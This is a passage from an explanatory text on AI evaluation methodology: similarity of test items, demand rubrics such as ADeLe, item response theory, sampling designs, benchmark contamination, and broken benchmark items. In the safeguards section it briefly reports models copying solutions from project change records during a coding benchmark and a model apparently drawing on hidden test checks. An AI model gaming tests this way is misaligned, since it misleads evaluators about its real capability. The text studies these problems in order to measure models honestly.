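An evaluator can compare real bug reports, which don't come from a template, by their text. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with related meanings get nearby lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*, which is *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|) and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The evaluator computes an embedding for every tested item and every case in the target domain, picks a threshold such as 0.8, and counts two cases as similar if their cosine exceeds it.

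Comparing tasks by text similarity takes little compute and works on any text. Evaluators can use it to see immediately that, for example, a tenth of this year's reports resemble nothing in the test. They also use it to look for near-duplicates of test items in training data.

Similar wording is weak evidence that two bug reports pose similar tasks, because users describe symptoms and the repair depends on the cause. "The app crashes when I save a file" may result from a misspelled variable or from two processes writing to the same file at once. The two reports could be identical even though one bug takes a minute to fix and the other takes a week.

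Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, provide some evidence on how well a question's wording predicts whether a model will answer it correctly. For each of 15 language models, they trained programs to make this prediction. One program saw only an embedding of the question, made by averaging fixed lists of numbers that represent its words. Another was a small language model that they fine-tuned on the full text of the questions.

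Zhou and colleagues scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model passed than to a random one it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On new questions from familiar tasks, the embedding predictor scored 0.805 and the fine-tuned one 0.840, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. When they kept whole tasks out of the training data, the scores fell to 0.740 and 0.788.

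A task's wording carries a good deal of information about success, but some of it is specific to the tasks the predictor has seen. Averaging fixed word lists is an old method that ignores word order, and better embeddings might lose less.

### The same skills

Two reports with nothing in common on the surface may call for the same work. Cognitive diagnostic models, the educational models behind the slip and guess probabilities in the first section, represent this with an item-by-skill table, usually called a *Q-matrix*. Someone who knows the subject lists the skills and marks which ones each item requires:

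| Report | Find the code from the report | Trace a value across files | Handle time zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled menu label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong total on an invoice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Event shown on the wrong day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reminder sent an hour late | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two items are similar if they have the same row, as the last two do.

*Position* gives two rules for deciding whether a model's skills equip it for an item. *S*ₖ is 1 if the model has skill *k* and 0 if it lacks it, and *Q*ᵢₖ is the table entry for item *i* and skill *k*. Under the AND rule, the model is equipped only if it has every required skill. The product of *S*ₖ raised to the power *Q*ᵢₖ over all the skills is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Under the OR rule, any one of the required skills is enough, as when a problem has several methods of solution. The slip and guess probabilities then give the chance of a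 pass.

An evaluator can use the table to locate a weakness. Suppose a model fixes the menu label but not the invoice. Suppose also that the AND rule applies, the slip probability is 0.1, the guess probability is 0.02, and each of the first two skills was as likely to be present as absent before the test. Bayes' rule then gives an 87% chance that the model can find the code but can't trace a value across files, a 9% chance that it has both skills and slipped, and a 4% chance that it can't find the code and fixed the label by luck. The evaluator can use the same reasoning to predict results on a combination of skills that no item has tested.

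That prediction assumes that combining skills adds no difficulty of its own. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) found that it can in competition mathematics. They labelled problems by the operations needed to solve them, such as counting, tracking constraints and transforming symbols. Their model did worse on several combinations than its results on pairs of operations would predict.

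Li and colleagues, who work at the Chinese technology company Baidu, also show that a list of skills can omit something important. They sort items into *capability slices*, groups of items that are alike in four respects:

- the information the model has to work from, such as a long passage or a table;
- the type of task;
- the operations needed to solve it;
- the form the answer must take.

Two items can need the same reasoning and still give different results if failing to stop writing lowers a model's score on only one of them. After further training, one model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from about 47 to 25, although most of its other scores rose. The model often produced the correct answer and then kept writing, which made it look worse at reasoning. An error in the training setup had stopped it from learning when to end a text. Correcting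 the error raised the score to 66 with the same training data.

They also chose new training examples to match the combinations the model handled badly. On the 2025 AIME papers, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 6.67% to 26.67%. That is a rise from two problems to eight out of 30, so it's encouraging but weak evidence that they had picked the right groups.

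More generally, a 1 in the table covers a wide range of tasks. Tracing a value through two short files and tracing it through forty both count as "trace a value across files". Splitting the skill into narrower ones helps, but if the evaluator splits far enough, every item has its own row and passing one is not evidence about any other.

### The same level of demand

A rating scale can record how much of a skill an item needs. The most developed method of this kind is ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), the subject of the Zhou paper. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

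ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as attention, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to complete it. Volume separates an item with fifty sums from an item with one, even if both need the same arithmetic. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or more", with three example items per level. Roughly, an item is at level *l* if a group of 10*ˡ* people would very probably include someone who gets it right. Two items are similar if they have the same level on all 18 rubrics.

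To build an ability profile for a model:

1. Rate every item in a large collection on all 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which gave 289,944 ratings. They checked it on a sample against the consensus of five people. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.
2. Run the model on all the items.
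3. Take one scale at a time. For each level, keep only the items on which no other demand is higher, so that the demand in question is likely to be what decides the result.
4. Plot the pass rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. Zhou and colleagues also fix the curve near zero at an imaginary level 20.
5. Take the area under the curve as the model's ability on that scale. This is normally the same as the level at which the model passes half the time.

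For example, 3,785 of the items were suitable for measuring Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science. It passed 62% of them, and its measured ability was 4.3. If an evaluator repeated the level-5 items 500 times, the average score would fall below 40%, but the pass rate at each level and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same. An ability of 4.3 means that the model passes about half the items at that level, not that it can handle anything up to level 4.

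The profile helps explain failures. In one of Zhou and colleagues' illustrations, a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the item demands 4. The same comparison can explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether models can "reason". Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the institutions involved, notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another, because the second test demands much more.

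Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings predict results on single items. For each of the 15 models they trained a random forest, a predictor made of many decision trees, on the 18 ratings plus a figure for how hard the answer is to guess. They then compared it with simpler predictors. These are the AUROC scores, again averaged over the models:

| What the predictor knows about the item | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
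|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 figures | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| The six most informative figures | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| Only GPT-4o's rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

The scores for all 19 figures are almost identical to those in the 2025 preprint. (Two captions in the 2026 supplement swap the labels of the last two columns, but the preprint and the rest of the supplement use the labels given here.) The predicted probabilities differed from the actual pass rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

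On new tasks, the ratings beat both wording-based predictors, which is good evidence that demand levels capture something wording misses. On new benchmarks, their advantage over a single difficulty rating is modest. The full set reaches an AUROC of 0.747 and the difficulty rating alone reaches 0.699. Since chance is 0.5, the difficulty rating achieves about four fifths of the full set's gain over chance. An evaluator who only wants to forecast results may therefore get most of the benefit from rating difficulty alone. The other scales are more useful for finding out why a model fails.

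Even the best of these predictors, with an AUROC of 0.747, ranks about one in four pairs of a passed and a failed item in the wrong order. That is far too often for the software company to use it to decide which patches to trust. Microsoft claims "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B in its summary. That figure looks like GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that are correct. The figures above also come from a predictor trained on each model's results. When Zhou and colleagues instead combined the ability profile with an item's demands in a fixed, untrained formula, the best version scored 0.757 on the whole collection.

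ADeLe will also misjudge some pairs of items, however well they are rated. Two nearly identical phrasings of a question normally receive the same levels, even if a model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues say that recent models are less sensitive to phrasing but not immune to it. ADeLe's collection has only about 300 items that test the modelling of other minds, and too few that are hard enough to challenge the best of the 15 models, all of which are now old. Estimates of abilities above 5 depend on extending the curve past the levels that the rubrics describe.

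### The same pattern of passes

An evaluator can also judge how similar two items are by which models pass them, without considering the items' templates, wording, skills or demands. If nearly the same set of models passes both items, then success on one is evidence of success on the other, whatever the reason for the overlap.

*Item response theory* turns this into a formula:

P(pass) = σ(*a*·*θ* − *b*)

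- *θ* is the list of a model's abilities. They are *latent traits*, which means that nobody observes them directly and the evaluator infers them from passes and failures.
- *a* is a list of the same length for the item, showing how strongly success depends on each ability.
- *a*·*θ* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.
- *b* is the item's difficulty.
- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 at *x* = 0, approaches 1 for large positive numbers and approaches 0 for large negative ones.

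Suppose a model has abilities *θ* = (2, 0). An item with *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = 1 depends only on the first ability, so the model's chance of passing is σ(2 − 1) = 73%. An item with *a* = (0, 1) and *b* = 1 is equally difficult but depends only on the second ability, so the model's chance of passing is σ(0 − 1) = 27%.

The evaluator starts with a table of passes and failures for many models on many items, and finds the values of *θ*, *a* and *b* that best fit it. Two items are similar if they have nearly the same *a* and *b*. If only *a* matches, the items require the same abilities but one is harder. Some evaluators also use *a* to decide how much weight to give an item.

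*Latent factor models* treat the score on a whole test as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus measurement error. Two tests are similar if the same factors have similar weights in both.

This specification has the advantage of needing no theory of what the items involve, so it can reveal similarities between problems that look unrelated and differences between problems that look alike. A serious practical limitation is that ordinary item response theory, as Zhou and colleagues point out, can't predict performance on an item that wasn't used to fit the model. When a user reports a new bug, its *a* and *b* are unknown until a good number of models have tried to fix it. One extension, the linear logistic test model, avoids this by calculating difficulty from rated demands, but that again requires someone to rate them.

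The results also depend on which models are included. Two studies, published a few months apart, applied factor analysis to language models. One found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and the other found a single general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the studies sampled different models.

A more basic problem is that results on two items can be correlated because of something that has little to do with either item. Suppose half of the models in the table are small and pass each of two items 10% of the time, and the other half are large and pass each 90% of the time. Within each half, results on the two items are independent. Over the whole table, a model that passes the first item has an 82% chance of passing the second, and a model that fails the first has an 18% chance. The items look closely related only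 because the table mixes small and large models. If an evaluator already knows that a model is large, a pass on the first item leaves its chance of passing the second at 90%.

Kearns argues that this happens on a large scale. He fitted several kinds of model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the same public ranking that Hardy and colleagues used. Ordinary latent factor models leave out each language model's parameter count, and their main factor seemed to be little more than a stand-in for it. Computer scientists use *observational scaling laws*, which reduce many benchmark scores to a few numbers and predict new scores from those. Kearns finds that the main number in these laws also tracks model size, and that the laws overfit because they don't account for measurement error.

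In his alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, model size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with measurement error at the last step. It fitted the data better than latent factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on held-out subtasks more accurately than observational scaling laws did. This supports separating size from capability before calling two tasks similar. However, the predictions were of average scores, so they don't establish that the structured capabilities model can identify which individual items are similar.

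### Similarity for people and for models

People rely heavily on their experience of other people when they judge whether two tasks are similar, but a language model may have only some of the skills that go together in people, such as those behind "legal reasoning".

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed people how someone or something had answered one question and asked how likely it was to answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks. The judgements were regular enough for a program to predict, but they were a poor match for how the language models of the time performed. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones, because people saw them answer a few hard questions well and then trusted them on questions the models got wrong.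 Those models are obsolete, but people using newer models still rely on a good answer when deciding what to ask next.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis et al., 2025) argues that an exam can test a person's grasp of a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, 20 yes-or-no questions about what counts as a haiku have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of answers, but people may give only five: the correct one and four common misconceptions. If two well-chosen questions catch all four misconceptions, anyone who gets both right understands haikus. The paper calls such a set of questions a *keystone*.

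A language model may not be limited to those five patterns. Two correct answers still leave 2¹⁸ possible patterns, about 262,000, and only one of them is entirely correct. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has *potemkin understanding* if it passes the keystone questions but gets others wrong in a way no human would. The term comes from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

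"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. It treated a correct definition as the keystone, meaning the answer that would indicate understanding in a person, and the models gave one about 94% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed about 40% of the time when producing or editing an example. When deciding whether something was an example, they were wrong roughly 27% of the time, a score of 0.55 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

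There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers show a distinctly non-human kind of failure. Plenty of students can recite a definition that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not be a keystone for people either. A better test would compare the models with people who gave equally good definitions. Defining a rhyme scheme is also easier than writing in one, so a model might do the first and fail the second because the demands differ, as ADeLe would predict. Stronger models have since replaced all seven, so current failure rates may differ.

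The argument doesn't depend on those rates. It shows that using a short test designed for people on a language model requires assuming that the model's possible misunderstandings are limited in the same way as people's. An evaluator who can't defend that assumption should ask for definitions, classifications and new examples separately, and not treat success at one as proof of success at the others.

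*Position* adds that educational models usually treat errors as random, whereas language models also make systematic ones. It proposes writing a result as

result = ability on the item + effect of phrasing + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Random errors tend to cancel out over many items, but the effect of using the same unhelpful prompt for every item doesn't, so the results on 200 items can all be wrong in the same direction. Two tests with exactly the same questions may therefore not be relevantly similar if conditions such as the prompt differ.

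This matters most for specifications that rely on human judgement. People choose the skills in a Q-matrix, and ADeLe defines its levels by how many people could succeed. ADeLe's predictions show that difficulty for people carries over to models to a useful extent, but the remaining errors show that it doesn't carry over completely. Specifying similarity by the pattern of passes across models needs no human judgement, but it requires test results first.

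### One pair of bugs under all five

Consider two invented reports from the same calendar project:

- **Report A:** "The monthly export leaves out events on the last day." The export code expects local times, but another file has already converted them to a standard time zone. The repair is one line.
- **Report B:** "Some people get the weekly reminder twice." Three files each convert the time differently, and the repair has to change all three consistently.

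Suppose also that 60 models have attempted both.

| Specification | How the reports compare | Similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Same template | Neither comes from a real template, but the evaluator collected both by the same rule: bugs in this project that a maintainer has confirmed | Yes |
| Close wording | One describes missing events and the other duplicate messages | No |
| Same skills | Both require finding the code, tracing a value across files and handling time zones | Yes |
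| Same demand | A rater might give A level 2 for logical reasoning and for volume, and B level 4 for both | No |
| Same pattern of passes | 45 models fix A and 15 fix B. All 15 that fix B also fix A | In one direction |

The wording doesn't show that both bugs come from mishandled time zones. The skill table shows this, but not how much harder B is. The demand levels show the difference in difficulty, but an unrelated bug could have the same levels as B.

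Three quarters of the models fix A, but every model that fixes B also fixes A, so a pass on B is strong evidence that a model can fix A. A quarter of all models fix B, and the share rises only to a third among those that fix A. Passing a test made up of bugs like A would therefore be weak evidence that a model can fix bugs like B, however many bugs the test contained.

The company won't have results from 60 models when a new report arrives, but it can have a maintainer list the skills each old report required and rate its difficulty. It can then check whether the ratings predict which of the 200 bugs the model fixed. If the model fixed one-line time-zone bugs far more often than three-file ones, the company should treat them as different kinds of task, even though both come from the same project under the same rule and need the same skills.

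## Choosing test items and keeping them unseen

The software company has several thousand old bug reports and can test the model on only about 200 of them. How it picks those 200 determines which cases the pass rate describes. The company also has to keep the model from seeing the answers before the test, and make sure that its checks accept correct patches and reject wrong ones.

### Ways to draw the items

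| Design | How the evaluator picks items | What the results support |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws from a list of all cases, such as last year's confirmed reports, or from a script that generates cases | An estimate of the pass rate over that list or script, with a margin for chance |
| Stratified | Divides the list into groups, such as projects, and draws from each | An estimate for each group, and for the whole list if each group counts by its true share |
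| Expert-written | Asks specialists to write new cases | An estimate for problems of the sort these specialists write |
| Adversarial | Keeps cases on which some model failed | Claims about those particular cases |
| Adaptive | Chooses each case in light of the results so far | The model's position relative to other models |

The company's 200 reports, ten from each project, are a stratified sample. This guarantees that every project is represented, but it gives them all equal weight. The claim is about the share of all reports the model can fix, so projects with more reports should have more weight. Suppose five busy projects produce 80% of all reports, and the model fixes 70% of their bugs and 90% of the bugs in the other fifteen. It then fixes 35 of the 50 sampled reports from busy projects and 135 of the 150 from quiet ones, for a total of 170 out of 200, or 85%. Over all reports it fixes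 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%, so the claim of at least 80% is false.

Experts can write new test items that are not on any existing list. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Nobody has a list of all such problems to sample from, so a margin of error covers only how much the score might vary with other problems by the same writers. It does not show whether those problems resemble the ones mathematicians work on.

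An adaptive test searches for the difficulty at which a model starts to fail. *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that if a model fails an item of difficulty 0.8 and passes one of difficulty 0.6, its ability probably lies between the two, so much easier or harder items would add little. In item response theory, an item provides information *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *a* measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones and *p* is the model's chance of passing. This is 0.25*a*² at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.05*a*² at *p* = 0.95, so for the same *a*, one item that the model passes half the time gives about as much information as five that it passes 95% of the time.

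The raw pass rate on an adaptive test means very little. Strong and weak models may both pass about half their items, because the strong ones get harder items. The useful result is the ability estimate, which is relative to the models that the evaluator used to calibrate the items. An ability of 1.6 means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of those models.

### Items that models fail

The quickest way to build a hard test is to run a model on many cases and keep the ones it fails. The score on such a set is a poor guide to typical performance.

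Suppose the model always fixes 700 of 1,000 reports and fixes the other 300 half the time, so its overall rate is 85%. The evaluator runs it once and keeps only the 150 or so reports it failed to fix, so its score on those is 0% by construction. On a second run it scores about 50%, because all 150 come from the group it fixes half the time. The evaluator could mistake this for rapid progress, even though the model hasn't changed. Another model with the same overall rate, but whose failures are unrelated to the first model's, would score about 85% on the same 150 reports and look far better.

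A set like this is useful for studying weaknesses. To estimate the typical rate as well, the evaluator would have to include some cases the model passed and know how likely each case was to be included.

Choosing items that a model failed also selects faulty items. Suppose 5% of items reject every patch and the model fixes 95% of the bugs in the rest. Out of every 100 items, the faulty ones produce 5 failures and the sound ones 4.75, so faulty items cause more than half of the failures.

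OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports something similar in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects with automatic checks, much like the company's own test. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Because the review selected problems that o3 kept failing, that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the 500, and the audit didn't cover the other 362.

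### A few items in place of many

If models that pass hard items nearly always pass the easier ones too, most of a long test is redundant. With 32 difficulty levels in perfect order, five well-chosen items are enough to find the level where a model starts to fail, since each result halves the range. The evaluator can then look up how earlier models at that level did on everything else.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, a study from April, did this on a large scale:

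1. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks.
2. They split the models at random into 55 for fitting and 10 for testing, and repeated this with 20 different splits.
3. From the results of the 55 models on all the items, they fitted an item response model with one general ability that affects every item and a few narrower ones.
4. They gave each test model 16 items, one at a time. After each answer, the program updated its estimate of the model's abilities and picked the item that would most reduce the uncertainty of its predictions.
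5. They used the estimated abilities to predict the model's pass rate on 112 other tasks, and compared the predictions with its actual results on 128 items from each.

The mean absolute error was under 7 percentage points, and under 6 when the test models answered 128 items. Even a perfect predictor would miss by about 3 points on average for a model with a true pass rate of 70%, because the model's score on 128 items varies by chance. When the program also accounted for how much text each item requires, it reached an error of 7 points with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

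This method takes little compute, so it is useful for monitoring a model during training or getting a rough ranking. But the predictions rely on about six million results from the 55 other models as well as this model's answers to the 16 items. Those results include other models' answers on the tasks that the program was predicting. "Held-out" here means that the program hadn't seen this model's answers on those tasks. The method gives no prediction for a task on which nobody has run any models.

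Predicting a new model's results from a small set of items also relies on that model resembling the old ones. In the data of Krumdick and colleagues, a single factor explained almost 70% of the variation, and the hardest model to predict from 16 items was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which is specialised for mathematics. Averages over 112 tasks also hide bad predictions for particular tasks, such as SQuAD, a reading test on which results remained hard to predict after 128 items. Most of the tasks were short and had clear right answers. The main analysis left out models that reason at length before answering, though a small trial with one of them found no significant loss of accuracy.

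Predicting a score is different from establishing a capability because the prediction can be correct without anyone seeing the model do the task. A model's answers to sixteen general questions might correctly predict that it will fix 85% of the bugs in a benchmark, because earlier models with similar answers did. Insurers similarly predict accident rates from drivers' ages, but examiners don't grant licences on the basis of those predictions. Flaws in the benchmark also affect the prediction. If earlier models scored well because the answers had leaked, the method will predict a high score for the next model too, and will be right if the answers also leaked to that model.

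### What "held-out" requires

Developers train models on enormous collections of text that they rarely publish, so an evaluator usually can't check whether a test item was in the training data. Even with access to the data, checking for exact copies would not be enough.

Exact copies of test items are still common in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and a benchmark question, with the stopping rule turned off so that it would keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the input. One reproduced a typo from the original. An item counted as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched word for word.

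| Base model | HumanEval (programming) leaked | GSM8K (arithmetic) leaked | OpenBookQA (science) leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

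The model with the best average drops to last place. Its true rank is probably somewhere in between, because the adjusted average treats every leaked item as one the model couldn't have solved by itself. For example, ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to under 4%, which is not a credible measure of its programming ability. Word-for-word matching also misses a lot of leakage. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems with stricter tests, yet only 6.1% of it counted as leaked for the same model, presumably because its reference solutions are different.

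Training on a small number of copied test items can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training a small model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, against 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million. Fewer than 4,000 leaked examples thus gave more than half the gain that came from increasing the clean examples to 1.2 million.

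*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting every exact copy of a test item from the training data still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for near-duplicates of benchmark problems in the training data of Olmo 3, one of the few models whose developers publish that data. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the data from the first stage. For each benchmark problem, they found the training texts with the closest embeddings and had a language model judge whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other.

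Spiesberger and colleagues searched data that the Olmo developers had filtered by standard methods. They found at least one near-duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. When they applied the published filters of several laboratories to these duplicates, no single filter removed more than 6.5%. The MBPP result looks solid, because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain. With 100 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of pairs would find at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems, so the figure's accuracy depends heavily on how many mistakes the second check of flagged pairs removed. The judge also missed some real duplicates, and the search skipped most of the data, both of which would make the figure too low.

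Training on some test items can also raise a model's score on similar items it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues took MuSR, a set of 250 generated stories that each require several steps of reasoning, and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of them. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the unseen half. It did no better on a different set of detective puzzles, but these were so hard for it that any improvement might not have shown. In a more realistic trial, they trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four near-duplicates of each story in one half. Accuracy on the unseen half was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the near-duplicates, though part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the version trained without them got worse.

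An evaluator who publishes half of a benchmark and keeps the other half secret may therefore reveal most of what the secret half tests. Training on near-duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, so the skill a model gains this way isn't always confined to one benchmark.

Finally, a developer can train a model on thousands of new tasks of the same type as the test items without using any of the items themselves. Whether this spoils the test depends on the claim the test is meant to support. The software company would welcome training on a million bug fixes, because it wants a model that fixes bugs. The same training would undermine an argument from bug fixes to reasoning in general, because the model may have practised fixing bugs far more than other kinds of reasoning.

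### Safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Private set | Copies of the items spreading on the internet | People with access can leak it, and testing a model on its developer's servers sends the items to the developer |
| Items written after the training cutoff | Copies in that model's training data | The next model may have seen them, and older near-duplicates may exist |
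| Regenerated variants | Reciting a particular answer | A model can learn the template, and a variant may be easier or harder than the original |
| Limited submissions | Tuning a model to the test by trial and error | Leaks into the training data continue, and developers can still pick the best of several tries |

FrontierMath is private, but Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. Outsiders cannot verify how anyone uses such access, so a score on the part that no developer can see is stronger evidence of capability.

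New items lose much of their value if the model can look up the answers during the test. The company Artificial Analysis dropped one coding benchmark from its rankings after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. DeepSWE guards against both this and leaks in training. Epoch AI says that people wrote its 113 programming tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, and that models work on them without internet access. The bug-fixing company would need to remove every later change from the copy of the code that the model receives.

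Hiding the checks from a model during the test doesn't help if the model saw them in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers Terminal-Bench, where models carry out tasks on a computer and hidden checks judge the result. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden checks as it worked, and its predecessor did so on one. In a separate trial, the researchers asked each version to list the instructions it had been given. Kimi K3.1 Pro included hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks, and its predecessor for six. For a task to harmonise music in the style of Bach, the newer version listed the exact range of notes that the checks allowed for each voice. Textbooks give conventional ranges for choral voices, so this example is weaker evidence than it looks that the model had seen the checks. The difference between the two versions is harder to explain without such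 exposure, although an automatic judge produced the counts.

Rewording is the easiest way to make variants. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), paraphrasing the questions changed models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. Models tended to do relatively better on the original wording of older benchmarks, as would be expected if the questions had leaked, but the trend was not statistically significant.

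Limiting submissions reduces how much a developer can gain from luck and from tuning a model to the test. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model that all have a true pass rate of 85%, the highest score on 200 items will average nearly 90%. Allowing only one submission per model removes this advantage only if the developer can't submit each version under a new name.

### Writing the test again

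Evaluators can check for leakage by writing a second set of items to the same rules and comparing the scores. The difference has several causes:

old score − new score = effect of having seen the old items + difference in difficulty + chance

In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs for ImageNet. Models scored lower on them, but their ranking hardly changed. This suggests that scores fell because the new photographs were harder, since leakage would probably have helped some models more than others. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the best models of the time did about as well on both.

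To separate leakage from difficulty, the evaluator needs test-takers who can't have seen the old items, such as models trained before the items were published or people who have never had access to them. If the model falls from 85% on the old items to 75% on the new ones, and an older model falls by 6 points, difficulty probably accounts for about 6 of the 10 points. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, since with 200 items in each set, the 95% interval for the 10-point drop runs from about 2 to 18 points.

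The closest recent equivalent is MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the solutions and checks to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Falls this large are surprising for tasks that began as new and unpublished, but the changes may have made the tasks harder. Every model in the rerun could have seen the originals, so it can't show how much of the fall comes from familiarity.

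A new item can be too close to known ones or too far from them. If the company takes an old report and changes the names, the model may recall the published fix. If the company invents a puzzle unlike anything a user would report, a failure is hardly evidence about how the model would handle users' bugs. The company should still include some familiar bugs, because many of next year's bugs will resemble ones that programmers have fixed before. If a third of future bugs are like that, about a third of the test should be too. The company can search public code for near-duplicates of each report and give separate pass rates for familiar and unfamiliar bugs.

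### Defective items

An unseen item is useless if its answer key is wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can add features to existing software. It withdrew that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and those 286 were then reviewed twice. In one review, software agents investigated each task in its own code and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the share at about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so there may be more broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong about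 an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of *unsolvable* tasks at 15% to 24%. That category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

Most of the faults cause good work to fail. Some checks require details missing from the description, such as a function with a particular name. Some descriptions omit a requirement or suggest the wrong behaviour. Other checks cover too little, so an incomplete patch passes. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

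Suppose a share *f* of items fail every patch, a share *h* pass every patch, and a model solves a share *c* of the rest. Its score is then *h* + (1 − *f* − *h*)*c*. With *f* = 25% and *h* = 5%, a weak model that solves 20% of the sound items scores 19%, and a strong one that solves 90% scores 68%. The faulty items lower the weak model's score by only 1 point but the strong model's by 22, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 49.

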